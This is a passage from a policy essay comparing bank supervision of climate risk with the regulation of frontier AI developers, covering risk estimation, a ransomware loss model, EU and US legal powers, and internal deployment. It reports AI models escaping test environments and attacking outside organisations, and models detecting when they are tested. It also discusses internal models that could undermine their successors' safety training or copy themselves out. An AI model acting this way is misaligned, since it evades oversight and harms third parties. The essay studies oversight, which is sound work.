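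That answer works only if climate risk is material, which Waller disputes. A supervisor also has to choose among many drivers of risk. Waller mentioned geopolitics, dependence on computer systems and a shrinking labour force, and nobody would call it political to leave the labour force out of a guide. The ECB could reply that it also examines cyber security and geopolitical risk closely. Still, a separate climate guide with 13 expectations is a choice about priorities, and the ECB has to defend it with evidence about banks.

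Bowman's worry about secrecy deserves a better answer than it has received. The American principles explicitly left lending decisions to banks, but outsiders cannot see what an examiner asks for in a private meeting. The ECB's penalty announcements were also too brief for outsiders to judge its demands. Supervisors could publish anonymised examples of what they accepted and rejected, to help outsiders distinguish a request for a flood map from pressure to stop lending to an oil company.

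### What evidence could settle it

Neither American decision rested on a good estimate of losses. In 2023 the agencies wrote that climate risks were "likely" to affect banks, and in 2025 they withdrew the principles without presenting evidence that the risks had fallen. Fed Governor Michael Barr dissented for that reason. In *Statement on the rescission of the principles for climate-related financial risk management*, Barr (2025) listed Hurricane Helene, the California wildfires and the floods in Central Texas as signs that the danger was growing, but he did not name a bank that these disasters had weakened.

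Researchers could look for such banks among lenders with most of their loans in one area, because averages across all American banks can hide a few severe cases. They should also separate places where insurance remained available from places where insurers had withdrawn. Waller's case would be much stronger if concentrated lenders came through disasters well even where insurers had withdrawn, but if several came close to failing, it would be hard to argue that supervisors should treat climate risk as a distraction.

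A much quicker test is to check where the loans are. In the Bank of England's third scenario, 10% of the postcode areas analysed accounted for 45% of the losses on mortgages. With only addresses and a reasonable flood map, a supervisor could list the banks with a large share of their mortgages in such areas. If the list were short, the supervisor could justify leaving most banks alone and concentrate on material risks, as Bowman wants, without requiring thirty-year projections from anyone.

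Bowman's claim about distraction also needs evidence. Both she and Waller cited the bank failures of spring 2023. Waller told the Madrid audience that supervisors should focus on near-term risks, and *Fed's Waller says worried about things like bank runs, not climate change* (Schneider, 2023) quoted his concern about runs like the one on Silicon Valley Bank. But when that bank failed in March 2023, the Fed's climate principles were still a draft, and its pilot had only just started and involved six other banks. Climate work is therefore unlikely to explain what supervisors missed there. Records of how examiners spent their time and which warnings they left unresolved would be a better test of whether climate work later crowded out anything important.

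The American withdrawal also provides a rough test of whether the principles changed what banks do. Cook (2025), in *Statement on the Recission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*, expected large banks to keep monitoring weather risks because they would find it useful. If they do, the principles may have added little. The six banks in the pilot are poorly suited to this test because they operate abroad and some had already done climate exercises for foreign supervisors. Banks with just over $100 billion in assets and almost no foreign business would show more clearly what banks do once supervisory pressure ends.

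### Law, politics and independence

The American principles needed no new statute, so the agencies could introduce and cancel them quickly. The law on safe banking did not change when the principles took effect in 2023 or when they ended in October 2025, and an examiner can still ask a bank about a material flood risk. But *OCC withdraws climate risk management principles*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, predicted that the OCC's exit would give banks the confidence to "push back" against examiners who did so. The principles were not binding and had mattered mainly because banks believed that their supervisors took them seriously.

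Political support mattered. The same lawyers wrote that many people had expected the OCC's decision after the change of president. Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025) reported that the October withdrawal followed pressure from President Trump and Republican lawmakers. The White House budget office had classed the withdrawal as a significant regulatory action.

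It is harder to say how much this pressure influenced the Fed, whose governors have long, fixed terms to protect them from it. Green Central Banking's *US banking regulators withdraw climate risk principles* (2025) reported that critics called the withdrawal politically motivated. But Waller and Bowman had opposed the principles under the previous president, so they had not changed their minds to suit the new one. Waller had repeated the argument from Madrid in a 2023 statement, and his entire 2025 statement was "Good riddance." Their views do not explain why the Fed's board, which had issued the principles in 2023, withdrew them two years later. A memo to Fed staff, quoted in ESG Today's *U.S. Federal Reserve, FDIC Scrap Climate Risk Management Framework for Banks*, said only that the principles "may be distracting" large banks from material risks.

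In Britain, the pressure was to do more. None of the 59 respondents in 2025 challenged the case for regulating climate risk. Twenty said the PRA should pay more attention to the harm that banks and insurers do to the climate, and 16 commented on its decision to leave out nature-related risks. The PRA declined to widen the statement, citing on the first point its objectives of keeping firms safe and protecting insurance policyholders. A separate Bank of England committee, responsible for the stability of the whole financial system, has a secondary objective of supporting the government's economic policy, which included the transition to net zero. British supervisors could therefore work on climate risk without opposing the government.

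British law protects the programme little better than American law protected the principles. The PRA replaced SS3/19 with SS5/25 on its own authority, effective on publication, and could presumably withdraw SS5/25 the same way. In the euro area, by contrast, CRD VI now requires banks to plan for climate risk, and only the EU's legislators can remove that duty. But they cannot as easily ensure that the ECB keeps assigning enough supervisors to check the plans.

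## What regulators of frontier AI can measure and demand

Regulators of frontier AI in late 2026 are roughly where the ECB was in 2020. They have good reason to think that the companies they oversee could contribute to severe harm, such as a large cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon, but they have no reliable estimate of how likely it is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for conclusive data.

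### What tests, incidents and experts show

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is better at hacking than its last one, and a regulator wants to know how much harm criminals could do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, states that the main aim of a risk assessment is to understand how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. The regulator will find plenty of evidence about severity or likelihood, but very little that establishes both.

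The developer will probably start with capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Cybench, for example, has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) took scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench as the state of the art in October 2025. A high score is good evidence that a model can do such tasks, but it does not show how many criminals would use the model, whether its safeguards would stop them or how much their victims would lose.

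Developers usually set score thresholds and add certain protections when a model reaches one. Murray and colleagues object that this does not measure risk, so nobody can work out how much the protections reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

Developers can no longer count on the low test scores that used to offer some reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to the Singapore document, some developers also could no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from cyberattacks. Such results justify caution, but they are compatible with a probability of harm of one in ten or one in ten thousand. Test results have also become weaker evidence because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a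 dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

Incident records are better evidence of harm because they describe events that have happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that incidents of criminal misuse were numerous and growing rapidly, with strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. But it relied on an OECD database of media reports, which misses attacks that journalists never heard about and may grow simply because journalists take more interest. Bengio and colleagues found that there was still limited systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted scams and blackmail are.

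Two developers had incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. These incidents show that models can escape a developer's controls. To calculate how often they do, a regulator would need to know how many tests the companies had run without an escape, and the resulting rate would still be a poor guide to the chance of an attack that kills people.

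Experts can at least estimate the probability of events that have never happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies took no new measures, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures, they put both at about 12%.

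The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% is fairly narrow, from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it only shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

The experts may also have interpreted the question differently. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One expert could therefore have reached $100 billion by adding up five years of AI-assisted theft, while another might have been thinking of a single disaster, such as a pandemic.

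Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The panel's 21.5% is about 60 to 2,000 times as high, but much of the gap must come from differing definitions, because at least one tournament counted only catastrophes with 800 million deaths or more. Saeri and colleagues found that estimates on forecasting platforms were broadly consistent with their panel's, to within a factor of ten. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, similar to the one between British banks' loss estimates for the same borrower.

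The disagreement may matter less than it seems. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths means 80,000 expected deaths, which would justify a lot of regulation if anyone could trust the 0.01%. But that estimate doesn't help the regulator decide about the new hacking model, because neither the panel nor the tournaments estimated how much one company's release adds to the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored when expert judgement is suitable for frontier AI and what its limits are.

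### A worked estimate of ransomware losses

A quantitative risk model tries to connect test scores to harm. Murray and colleagues, most of whose core team worked at the research organisation SaferAI, built nine such models for cyberattacks. The one they documented most fully concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand money. It covers groups of about ten skilled criminals who attack companies with $10–50 million in revenue. The calculation is:

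expected yearly loss = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

The researchers first estimated these inputs for a world in which AI gives the criminals no real help.

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | – | 6.4% | – |
| Average ransom per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
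| Average recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The middle column implies 2,000 attempts a year, of which 128 succeed. At roughly $0.8 million each, they cost about $102 million.

The formula resembles the one for a bank's expected loss on its mortgages, but a bank can look up its exposure in its books, whereas every input here is an estimate. The researchers arrived at ten groups by assuming 700 criminal affiliates and applying a series of rough fractions. Three ways of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and they settled on 200. If there are 40 groups instead of ten and nothing else changes, the loss rises to about $410 million.

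To account for AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each input in the ransomware case would change if the criminals had a model that could solve a particular test task. The full set of scenarios needed thousands of estimates, so the researchers also had a language model simulate five experts.

The simulated experts' most likely loss was $103 million with AI as capable as the best models of October 2025, almost the same as without AI. But the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks in the two tests, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The most likely value is a poor summary of such lopsided ranges because the average, which is what "expected loss" means, is well above it. A regulator who saw only the $103 million figure would conclude that AI had made almost no difference.

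The human experts expected AI to increase the losses by much more than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as much. Some allowed for their own uncertainty by giving wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, but others hardly widened theirs.

In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the losses. Murray and colleagues explain that the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers, and that they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. At least the second effect comes from the method.

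Part of the ransomware estimate can be checked against real losses. If all ransomware criminals earned about as much as the groups in the model, ransoms would total roughly $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024. This supports the model's starting figures but not its estimate of AI's effect. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a test score to a change in any of the model's inputs.

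The researchers also assume that criminals can get past a developer's safeguards, and they leave out any improvement in victims' defences. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimate. But they do not model rare, extreme losses separately, and those could account for much of the true average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The model is more useful for finding out what experts disagree about. One may think that AI will mainly attract new criminals, while another thinks it will help existing ones succeed more often. The regulator can investigate both claims, which it would not have known to do if both experts had just called the risk "high". But even a perfect version of the model would give only the expected loss from one kind of crime against one kind of company, not the chance of a catastrophe.

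Researchers lack even baseline figures for the risk from biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of records of breaches and software flaws, while experts on biological risk must reason about attacks that have not occurred.

### How the difficulty compares with climate risk

| | Climate risk to banks | Severe harm from frontier AI |
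|---|---|---|
| Loss history | Records of floods and defaults, mostly from earlier conditions | Decades of data on cyberattacks, but no comparable data on biological attacks |
| Horizon | Years to decades | Months to a few years |
| Agreed scenarios | A common set from a network of central banks | No widely accepted set |
| Underlying science | Strong on warming, much weaker on economic damage | No theory that reliably predicts what a new model can do |
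| Speed of change | Mostly gradual, with possible abrupt shifts | Test results can be out of date within months |

An AI regulator arguably has a better loss history for ordinary cybercrime than the ECB has for climate risk, because victims pay ransoms every day and some of those payments are recorded. For the worst harms, its loss history is much poorer. A bank can study New York after Hurricane Sandy to learn how a flood affects house prices, but nobody has a comparable case for an AI-assisted biological attack. Old data can also mislead in both fields. Murray and colleagues warn that cybercrime figures more than a year old may not describe the present, because criminals and defenders keep adapting to each other.

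The shorter horizon helps because a regulator can compare forecasts for 2027 with events fairly soon and give more weight to the forecasters who did well. Nobody will know until 2050 whether a bank's 2050 projections were any good. This works better for frequent harms than for catastrophes, because a given year will probably pass without a disaster whether the forecast was 1% or 0.01%, so the outcome does little to show which forecaster was better.

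The lack of agreed scenarios makes AI developers harder to compare. The ECB could give 41 banks the same flood scenario and compare their results. If one AI developer tests whether its model can help a novice and another tests whether its model can help a trained biologist, their results may differ even if the models are equally capable. A regulator could fix this by writing common scenarios. Murray and colleagues chose nine for cyberattacks, which suggests that the task is manageable in that area. Scenarios for a model that escapes its developer's control would be harder to agree on.

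The most serious difference is probably in the underlying science. Climate scientists disagree about how fast and how far some changes will go, but they understand why greenhouse gases warm the planet. AI researchers cannot reliably work out a model's abilities from how they built it. Bengio and colleagues describe these abilities as "jagged", meaning a model may do very well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A model's result on one test is therefore an uncertain guide to its result on another.

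AI regulators can experiment, whereas climate supervisors cannot flood a town to see how many borrowers default. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, with and without its safeguards. They can also give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Murray and colleagues would prefer more studies of this kind to expert guesses, but they note that such studies are expensive, sometimes impractical, and limited to existing models.

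The speed of AI progress makes the regulator's job harder in nearly every way. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best-known model of May 2024, solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by October 2025 Murray and colleagues put the state of the art at 55%. The ECB gave banks four years to meet its expectations, and the loans and houses changed only slowly in that time. What other companies do can also make an AI model's risk assessment outdated. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better at hacking than earlier models, and the Singapore document reports that scientists broadly expected comparable abilities to spread within months, in some cases through models that anyone can download and that have ineffective safeguards.

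Severe harm from AI is therefore harder to measure than climate risk, although common cybercrime may be easier. As with climate, a regulator that cannot put a figure on the loss can still read a developer's assessment and look for what is missing. How much this achieves depends on what the law lets the regulator do about a bad assessment.

### Can a regulator reject a bad assessment?

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most of this work was voluntary. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. This is a reason not to rely on voluntary work alone. A bank's shareholders bear the first losses if it underestimates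 its flood risk, but if a developer underestimates the danger of a model, most of the harm may fall on other people.

The ECB could call a bank's assessment inadequate and order a better one by a set date. AI regulators have very different powers.

| Regime | Main demands on developers | Can the authority reject an assessment and order a better one? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks; give the European Commission information and access to models | Probably, but no case has settled it |
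| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Not expressly |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not expressly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | An auditor can criticise it, but an audit is not an order |
| White House accord | Form an internal safety team; hire an outside auditor | No, because the commitments are voluntary |

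The European Commission comes closest to the ECB's position. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. According to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and require a developer to correct problems or reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing to answer a request for information.

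Access to the model may be more useful to a regulator than the documents. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it does) and everything the developer's employees can use. The European Commission can appoint independent experts and make the developer switch off any logs that would reveal what is being tested.

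Suppose the developer of the new hacking model reports that the model refuses to help with attacks. The Commission's experts could run it without its safeguards to see what it could do for a criminal who got around them. If the developer had never run this test, that would be as clear a gap as a bank's missing flood map, and the experts could point it out without estimating a loss.

It is less clear whether the Commission could then order a new assessment. Its powers cover corrective measures and measures to reduce risk, and redoing a poor assessment seems to count as a corrective measure. But a developer could argue that it had already assessed the risk in its own way, as a bank could have told the ECB in 2020. The Commission would then have to show that the assessment did not meet the Act's requirements.

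Some of the Commission's other powers are stronger. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial look suggests that a developer has broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can also reopen a closed case if the remedies prove ineffective or the model's risks change significantly. This is useful because new ways of misusing a model may appear after a case ends. The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine.

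The breaches of summer 2026 may be the first real test of how far the Commission can go in judging a developer's risk assessment. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. By 6 December, the Commission had only sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

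But the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. If it does not, the Commission could judge the assessment of a model on the market but might have to ignore the period when the developer was first learning what the model could do. That would be a serious gap, since a model can evidently do damage before it reaches the market.

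The Commission also needs people to read the assessments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate for its task. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission could manage with a smaller organisation than the ECB's because there are far fewer frontier developers than large banks. But it would need staff who can design a better test than the developer did, and such people could probably earn more working for the developer.

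American states rely mainly on making companies publish their frameworks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A first violation in New York can cost a developer up to $1 million. Both laws let outsiders read and criticise a company's framework, but neither expressly lets the state send back a weak risk assessment.

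California can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own safety framework, which resembles the ECB's check of client files against banks' own policies. But a company can protect itself by promising less. The state will find it hard to prove that a company broke a commitment to "appropriate testing" of a model's hacking ability. If the framework names the tests and the scores that would delay a release, anyone with the results can check whether the company kept to it.

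*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The value of these audits depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could approve one that carefully followed a poor framework. Auditors could find the kind of blind spot that the ECB found at nearly every bank if they also asked which risks the framework leaves out. The state would still need a legal basis to order the developer to fill that gap.

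The federal government has settled for voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know what will be checked. A company that received a bad report could decide for itself how to respond.

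The US government has had more influence than the accord suggests. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. Such a delay can prevent harm, but it doesn't oblige the developer to improve its own assessment, and the next release may raise the same problem.

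In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but chose not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). There is a good argument for keeping the details of some tests secret, since they could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. But the government could publish the list of dangers it tests for, and what it does when a model fails, without revealing the test questions. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a delayed release reflects a dangerous model or a political preference, the suspicion Bowman raised about climate supervision of banks.

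## Applying the ECB's sequence to an AI developer

Suppose a developer sells a model that refuses to help with hacking. The developer's risk assessment covers what criminals could do with this model, even if they got around the refusals. It does not cover a newer, more capable model that employees use inside the company without those refusals. Copies of the newer model write most of the company's software, start training runs and can reach the servers that hold the company's other models.

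Something close to this already happens. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies that internally use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. It adds that these companies can give internal systems permissions no customer would get, and it cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, developers will use the most advanced systems before anyone else.

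The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that an internal model could weaken its successor's safety training, copy itself out of the company or be stolen. An assessment of what customers might do with the public version would miss all three risks. Such dangers are no longer theoretical. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, reports that Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents around the time of the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches in summer 2026 (LawAI (2026)).

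### From an expectation to a binding order

The table applies the ECB's six steps to this developer.

| Step | What the regulator would ask for | Evidence that could answer it | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published expectations | An assessment of every setting in which a model works, including inside the company | None yet | A law that covers internal use |
| Self-assessment | A list of internal models, with their permissions and missing safeguards | Access records, test reports, names of those responsible | Power to demand information about unreleased models |
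| Comparative review | The same answers from every developer, and a sample of AI agents to trace | Activity logs, staff interviews, tests of the unrestricted model | Power to inspect the company and use its models |
| Dated shortcomings | A fix for each gap by a set date | A plan with milestones, then the finished work | None, because the letter does not bind the company |
| Binding decision | A complete assessment of internal use by a new date | The new assessment | Power to reject an assessment and order a better one |
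| Daily penalty | A payment for each day of delay | The day on which the assessment became adequate | A statute that sets a daily charge and a ceiling |

Before it publishes anything, the regulator has to define internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require a developer's safety framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use. They also require a review before the developer uses a model "extensively" internally, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the word. The regulator could count a model as in internal use once the company relies on it for important work, lets it reach sensitive systems or runs it with fewer safeguards. The developer's internal model meets all three conditions, but the regulator would depend on the company to report them. A threshold based on the computing power spent running the model would be easier to verify. But it might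 catch a harmless model that summarises meetings all day and miss a dangerous one that the company runs once a week.

In the EU, duties on general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal use would also trigger these duties, because a recital in the AI Act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they read the exemption as not covering a model that speeds up commercial development. These boundaries remain untested. The ECB was in a similar position in 2020, when it read a duty to assess climate risk into articles that did not mention climate.

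An expectation can be a broad principle, such as that AI systems should be safe, or a specific rule, such as a required test protocol. *From Principles to Rules* describes the two as having complementary strengths and weaknesses. The expectation "assess every setting in which the model works" combines them by leaving the method to the developer while requiring full coverage, which the regulator can check.

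In its self-assessment, the developer might reply that internal use is not a material risk because it trusts its employees. The regulator would then ask for the basis of that claim, as the ECB did with banks that reported no flood risk. Access records would show which models can change the company's software, and test reports would show whether anyone had tried to make the unrestricted model misbehave. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes further measures that an auditor could verify, including the share of a model's work that a human examines. If the internal model makes 10,000 changes to the company's code each day and employees read 200, they review 2%. The regulator can ask why the developer considers 2% enough, even though the figure doesn't estimate harm.

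The regulator can get these answers only if it knows the internal model exists. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because regulators can demand documents only about systems they already know of, and only the company knows what it runs internally. New York will require large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. Both states receive quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, but not the underlying test data. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must submit a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the regulator mainly sees a general description of procedures.

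Requiring developers to list their internal models without being asked would solve much of this. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents, which could serve this purpose if they included systems used only inside the company.

For the comparative review, suppose the regulator sends the same questions to five developers and four have assessed their internal coding agents. The fifth could then hardly claim that nobody knows how to do such an assessment. Next, the regulator could choose the agents with the widest permissions, much as the ECB chose banks' riskiest clients, and compare what each agent was allowed to do with the log of what it did. Public statements are also useful outside evidence, because a developer that tells investors its models write most of its code will struggle to convince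 a regulator that internal use is immaterial.

The letter that follows might list three shortcomings: the developer has no inventory of internal agents, has not tested the unrestricted model, and has nobody with the authority to withdraw the model's permissions. Fixed dates suit the inventory but work less well for the tests, because the model keeps changing. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily in February. By March it may have very different capabilities, even though the company considered each change too small to report. The regulator could therefore require a new assessment before certain events, such as giving the model internet access or letting it start training runs.

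If the developer does not respond adequately, the regulator needs the power to issue a binding decision. ARI distinguishes between checking that a developer follows its own framework and checking that the framework is good enough. The developer in the example would pass the first check because it never promised to assess internal use, but it would fail the second. California and New York have not clearly given themselves the power to act when a developer fails the second check.

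As the ECB did with Crédit Agricole, the regulator could find that the developer had no appropriate basis for identifying its risks, because it had never examined its most capable model. The regulator would not have to state in its decision how likely that model is to escape.

### The timetable and the daily penalty

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, o1 in September and o3-mini the following January, about one notable model every four months. The table compares that pace with ABANCA's case. Dates for the later stages of the case come from the ECB's decision. The last column is an illustrative timetable for an AI regulator with only five companies to review.

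| Stage | ABANCA | Model releases in that time | Illustrative AI timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the guide to the self-assessment results | 12 months | 3 | 1 month |
| To the comparative review results and letters | 11 months | 3 | 2 months |
| To the general deadline for the assessment | 5 months | 1 | 1 month |
| To the binding decision | 8 months | 2 | 1 month |
| To the date set in the decision | 4 months | 1 | 1 month |
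| To the announcement of the penalty | 19 months | 5 | 2 months |
| Total | 59 months | 15 | 8 months |

At the ECB's pace, the developer would have replaced the model about ten times before it had to comply with the binding decision. On the shorter timetable, it would have to comply within six months of the first published expectation. Later cases would be quicker because the regulator would already have its expectations and questionnaire. It could go from a letter to the deadline in a binding decision in three months, less than the gap between two releases. But a month may be too short to test a complicated internal system properly, and a regulator that insists on that deadline could get a hurried document.

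To calculate a penalty, assume that the developer has an annual turnover of €30 billion and that the law copies the ECB's ceiling:

daily ceiling = 5% × €30 billion ÷ 365 = about €4.1 million

At that rate, a 75-day delay like Crédit Agricole's would cost about €308 million. But if Crédit Agricole's turnover was €20 billion, as assumed earlier, it paid only 3.7% of its ceiling. At the same percentage, the developer would pay about €151,000 a day, or €11.3 million for 75 days.

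Whether €151,000 is enough depends on what the developer gains by waiting. At 4% interest, putting off a €5 million assessment would save only about €550 a day. But the regulator might also order the developer to stop using the internal model until the assessment is finished. If the model does the work of 2,000 engineers who each cost €1,000 a day, obeying the order would cost €2 million a day, and the developer would save money by paying €151,000 and continuing to use the model. To change that, the penalty would have to exceed €2 million a day, about half the ceiling. The ECB probably charged a far smaller share of the ceiling in both of its climate cases.

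### Proposals for supervising AI developers

Many AI laws and bills apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the law to companies instead. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that training compute has become a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, outperformed many larger ones at coding, and models like it do better with more computing power to work on each question. A law based on models also has to define when a modified model counts as a new one.

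Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks do not come from a model's properties. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also use a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the danger would then depend partly on its other systems and staff. Under their approach, the developer in the example would have to account for everything it does with its models, which would avoid an argument about whether the unrestricted version is a separate model.

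A company could try to escape the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They have no good answer to the concern that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below any spending threshold. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. That figure leaves out earlier research, so DeepSeek would not necessarily fall below $1 billion a year, but the example shows how quickly a fixed spending threshold can go out of date. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update the definition.

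Wills's proposal in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* is the closest to the ECB's approach. A law would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings and learn about unreleased models. At first they might only spread good practice among developers, but they could later delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. Wills argues that detailed rules would soon be obsolete, while supervisors can adjust as they learn. The drawbacks include arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for companies, officials who become too friendly with the industry, and a store of secrets that would attract hackers.

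In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim. The example only partly meets this test. If the developer has written nothing about internal use, a rule that every assessment must cover it would be enough. A supervisor's judgement is needed when the developer has written something and the regulator must decide whether it is good enough.

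Winter and Bullock, who work at LawAI, would have governments start with less, by collecting information, requiring audits, protecting whistleblowers and hiring experts now but holding off on licensing. They argue that governments predict technology badly and find rules hard to undo. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But a regulator takes years to build, so waiting for clear proof of danger would leave it unprepared. They consider the burden on companies small. A federal reporting rule that the government later abandoned would have required about five developers to send one email every few months.

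This plan would support the ECB's sequence as far as the comparative review, and its audits would check whether a company's policies are adequate. It is less clear what would happen to a developer that ignored its auditor. After the incidents of summer 2026, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, said voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal use.

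The wording of such duties can determine which incidents they cover. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Hugging Face breach might not count as a serious incident under the Act's definition for AI systems, because "property" there seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission has tried to avoid this problem in its guidelines on AI models.

ARI would go further than Winter and Bullock. A standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would examine each developer's safety practices, including its internal use of models. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and would report any material change within four business days. Private examiners might eventually share the work, but only the government could judge whether a framework was adequate. The scheme would expire after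 nine years unless Congress renewed it.

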